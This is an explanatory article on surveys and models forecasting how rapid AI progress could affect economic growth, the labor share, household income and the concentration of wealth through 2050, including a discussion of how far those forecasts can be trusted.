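If the labor share falls from 55.5% to 45%, output has to grow by 23% to keep total pay unchanged. For total pay to rise by 24%, as median income does in the economists' rapid case, output has to grow by 53%. The annual growth rate required depends on how quickly the labor share falls.

| Time the labor share takes to fall from 55.5% to 45% | 25 years | 10 years | 5 years |
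|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output per household that keeps pay level | 0.8% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Yearly growth in output per household that raises pay by 24% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 8.9% |

Over 25 years, GDP growth of a little over 2% a year is enough if the number of households grows by 0.5% a year. Economists expect faster GDP growth than that even without rapid AI progress.

A rapid fall in the labor share of income could reduce total pay even if the economy grows. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three possible paths to 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year, and the labor share drops from 60% to 45%. Output would have to grow by a third, or about 7.5% a year for four years, to keep total pay from falling. If growth picked up only toward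 the end of the period, total pay might still fall. Nearly one in five cognitive workers would also be unemployed, so many households could lose income even if total pay did not fall.

The small rise in median income is harder to explain in the economists' forecasts. Karger and colleagues calculate that the rapid case would produce a GDP of $54.7 trillion in 2050, about 2.3 times today's. After allowing for more households and a smaller labor share, pay per household would be about 66% higher, but median income rises by only 24%.

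Some of the gap could come from wider pay differences, or from households where nobody works any longer. Some probably arises because household income and GDP measure different things. The forecasts may also be inconsistent with each other, since each is the median answer to a separate question and few respondents will have checked their answers against one another.

### Who would own the additional wealth

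The same figures imply a very uneven division of wealth. In the best-guess forecast, GDP reaches $43.7 trillion in 2050 and the bottom 90% of households own 25% of wealth. In the rapid case, GDP reaches $54.7 trillion and they own 20%. If household wealth stays at its present multiple of GDP, the bottom 90% would own almost exactly the same amount in both cases, while the top 10% would own a third more in the rapid case.

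They would still be about 40% wealthier per household than they are now. But on these numbers, the top tenth gets all the household wealth that rapid AI adds. If a higher capital share raised asset values relative to GDP, as seems likely, the other 90% of households would get some of that added wealth.

Superforecasters expected rapid AI to raise growth about as much as economists did, but to have little effect on the top tenth's share in 2050, which they put at 75.0% in the rapid case and 74.5% in their best guess. On their view, AI would make nearly everyone richer by a similar proportion. They were also the group most likely to stress that politics could greatly change the outcome by 2050. Half of them saw at least a 10% chance that the top tenth's share would be 65% or lower in the rapid case, well below its present level.

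### Why economists disagree

Economists can give different forecasts because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI does to an economy. To separate these causes, Karger and colleagues divided the total variance (a measure of how spread out the forecasts are) into parts, using each economist's range of possible outcomes as well as the central forecast.

| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Top 10%'s wealth share, 2050 |
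|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 84% | 60% | 81% |
| Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI | 16% | 40% | 19% |
| Disagreement about how far AI will progress | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The last row is small because economists think rapid AI would add only about one percentage point to growth. They do disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But two economists at those quartiles would differ by just 0.13 points in their overall growth forecasts. Within the rapid scenario, the lower and upper quartiles of their growth forecasts are 2.9% and 4.5%.

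The finding depends on those modest expectations. If both economists thought rapid AI would add ten points to growth, the same disagreement about its likelihood would put their forecasts 1.3 points apart. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." This may be because his collection of forecasts includes some from people in the industry who expect far faster growth than the survey's typical respondent.

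Respondents may also have interpreted the same label differently. Some may have taken "rapid" to mean AI that barely meets the description, and others AI that goes far beyond it. Karger and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the apparent disagreement about economics. They think the effect is small, because most people who departed from the description did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

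In a more recent dispute that fits their finding, both sides expect very capable AI and disagree only about how quickly an economy can put it to use. Moll and Imas (2026), two economists who are "extremely bullish" about AI, argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that AI capabilities are already exploding, but that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. Amodei has suggested 10–15%, and another Anthropic researcher has advised people to plan for an economy that doubles in a year.

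### Whether 14% is now too low

The 14% was already on the low side by the time the survey ended. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same scenarios to a separate group, its monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the survey. The median AI expert gave it 23%, compared with 15%. (The 14% is higher than the survey economists' median because it is an average, which a few high answers pull up.) The two groups contain different people, so changes of mind don't explain all of the difference, but most of the survey's respondents had also answered earlier than the panel, some of them in October.

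An even higher figure from 2025 isn't comparable because it is an expected share of panelists, not a probability. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. If everyone were certain that 23% would choose it and most others would choose the moderate scenario, the rapid scenario would have no chance of coming first. The institute changed its wording after critics pointed out the difference.

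AI has since made large advances in research, one of the five areas the scenarios cover. In August and September 2025, the forecasters in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About a year later, Moll and Imas cited OpenAI's solution of one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as evidence that the explosion in capabilities had begun.

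That makes 14% look too low, at least for the parts of the scenario that involve thinking. It is weaker evidence about the rest, since a mathematical proof doesn't show that a robot can repair a sink in an unfamiliar house. Survey respondents were also predicting which scenario a panel of experts would pick at the end of 2030, and panelists could vote for either "moderate" or "rapid" if AI were superhuman at research but poor at physical tasks.

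Giving rapid AI progress a higher probability changes the inequality forecasts only slightly. Suppose the chances were 50% for rapid progress, 40% for moderate and 10% for slow. Averaging economists' forecasts for 2050 with these weights raises the top tenth's share of wealth from 75% to about 77%, lowers the labor share from 50% to 48%, and raises growth from 2.6% to 3.1%. Someone who thinks the survey badly underestimates AI's effects must therefore believe that economists are wrong about the effects of rapid progress, not just its probability.

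### Other estimates of growth

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of nearly twenty. The table lists several estimates that Karger and colleagues summarize, along with their own survey and Moll and Imas's baseline. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some measure output per hour, some total factor productivity and some GDP.

| | Added to growth each year (percentage points) | Added to output after ten years |
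|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| OECD (2025), countries highly exposed to AI | 0.4–1.3 | 4–14% |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.5–1.3 | 5–14% |
| Economists in the survey, rapid compared with slow AI by 2030 | 1.3 | 14% |
| Moll and Imas, compared with 2% growth | 2–3 | 21–34% |

Daron Acemoglu's productivity forecast differs from that of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel because they use the same formula with different inputs, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. In essence, the formula multiplies the share of work that AI can affect by the fraction of that work worth automating, and then by the cost saving.

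If AI can affect 20% of work, a quarter of that work is worth automating, and automation cuts its cost by 15%, productivity rises by 0.75% over a decade, or about 0.07% a year. If the figures are instead 60%, a half and 30%, productivity rises by 9%, or nearly 0.9% a year. None of the higher figures is outlandish, but together they make the estimated gain twelve times as large.

These inputs are dated because Aghion and Bunel relied on a study of the tasks GPT-4 could do with additional software, and Acemoglu looked at what seemed realistic for AI in the near term. Newer models can do more, which raises the first number. The second depends on how companies behave and may rise much more slowly. Aghion and Bunel also note that the gains would probably be temporary unless AI automates the production of new ideas. Their formula leaves this out, but AI researchers are now trying hard to achieve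 it.

In the Penn Wharton estimate, AI's boost to growth eventually fades. The total gain is 1.5% by 2035 and only 3.7% by 2075, so AI would add less than 0.04 percentage points to annual growth in the long run. If that is right, AI will do little for average living standards, and its main effect on households will be the concentration of wealth that the stock boom has already caused.

### The later panel and other countries

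In June and July 2026, the same panel's median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, more than double the recent rate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. That is higher than the 3.5% from economists in the March survey, mainly because the panel also includes experts who aren't economists. When the panel forecast US growth for the same case in February, the median was 4% among its economists and 5% among all its experts.

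The panel expected much smaller gains in developing countries. Even with rapid AI progress, it forecast growth there of close to 6% in 2050, compared with 4.4% in 2025. At recent growth rates, developing economies double in size relative to advanced ones in about 30 years. If developing economies grew at 6% and advanced ones at 5%, that would take more than 70 years. Some panelists feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, closing off the usual route to development for poor ones.

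Another group of economists sounded more hopeful. 冷眸 (2026) reported in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* that 54% of the 94 economists in a Financial Times survey published in October expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years. The two results are compatible, because the G20 includes large middle-income countries such as India and Brazil but hardly any of the poorest ones.

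Some of the benefits the panel expected would not appear in income statistics. The median expert forecast that US life expectancy, now 79, would reach 95 in 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. With rapid progress, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill 500,000 people in 2050 instead of 1.65 million. Many panelists thought people with higher incomes would gain more of the extra years of life. If they are right, a typical family could be much better off than its income suggests and still fall further behind the rich.

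The Forecasting Research Institute also found that experts expected almost no change in how satisfied people are with their lives. The world average, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 5.44 in 2025, and most forecasts for 2040 were 5.5 or 5.6 however AI developed. Panelists noted that the financial crisis and the pandemic had hardly changed the average either.

### How long the split between rich and poor might last

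Oxford Economics has made one of the few forecasts of when the gap might stop widening. McFee, its chief executive, told Pringle in January 2026 that the divide between rich and poor consumers would probably last until about 2035, and that rising share prices would let the rich spend more until then. McFee also expected jobs to grow at the top and bottom of the pay scale and perhaps to shrink in the middle, where people are often still learning the judgment that senior work requires. McFee thought AI might eventually bring rich and poor consumers closer together.

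The forecast assumes that businesses adopt AI slowly at first, then quickly, and then stop well short of full use because AI can't do physical trades. This excludes the rapid scenario, in which robots can do plumbing. If such robots arrived by 2030, electricians and builders would lose the protection McFee expects them to have, and a much wider divide could begin in 2035.

A crash could also end the split early. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed in November expect growth to continue and most often put the next recession in 2029 or later. They consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of that recession.

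### How far to trust the forecasts

Economists in the survey expected the labor share to be 54.3% in 2030, or 52.0% if AI progress was rapid, but it had already fallen to 52.8% by the second quarter of 2026. More than three quarters of the fall they associated with rapid AI progress happened within about a year and a half, though much of the latest drop came from a jump in prices that may reverse. This shows that ordinary shocks can move the labor share by as much as the economists expected AI to move it in five years, not that they underestimated AI.

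The sample is another reason for caution. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 121 took part, including just two of the well-known economists they had hoped for. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. This lowered the growth forecast for 2050 in the rapid case from 4.0% to 3.5%, and the participation forecast from 58% to 55%. Differences of that size between groups or surveys are best treated as noise.

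Many answers are also round numbers, such as 75%, 80% and $100,000, which suggests rough judgment more than calculation. Respondents saw a graph of past data while forecasting, and Karger and colleagues suspect that this may have kept some of them too close to historical trends. Superforecasters proved their accuracy on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting the distribution of wealth 25 years ahead.

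A deeper problem with the forecasts for 2050 is that the scenarios stop in 2030. Someone who accepts that AI can run companies and do research by then has to imagine the following 20 years without guidance from the survey. A labor share of 45% in 2050 is plausible if AI levels off or if people keep many tasks for themselves, but in models of full automation it would be close to zero. The economists' median forecasts imply that something holds AI back, and the survey can't show whether the economists had good reasons to expect that or just found the alternative hard to picture.

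For the rapid case in 2050, the typical economist gave an 80% chance that growth would be between 1% and 7% a year, and an 80% chance that the richest tenth would hold between 70% and 85% of wealth. The low end of the wealth range is slightly below the starting share. Economists are therefore fairly confident that AI won't make wealth much more equal, but they don't rule out that its distribution will stay the same.

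The forecasts also reflect what respondents expected governments to do. One economist found it hard to imagine that voters in a working democracy wouldn't demand redistribution if AI progressed quickly and far fewer people worked. The forecast of an 80% share for the top tenth therefore already includes some political response. The share could be higher without one, so the forecast doesn't show that policy is unnecessary.

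The economists preferred limited measures. About 72% supported paying for displaced workers to retrain, which they expected to raise participation by one percentage point in the rapid case. Only 37% supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, compared with 48% of the public, and only 14% supported guaranteeing everyone a job, compared with 57% of the public. Karger and colleagues asked how each policy would affect growth and participation, but not how it would affect the distribution of wealth. None of the six policies they listed would give households a share of capital ownership.
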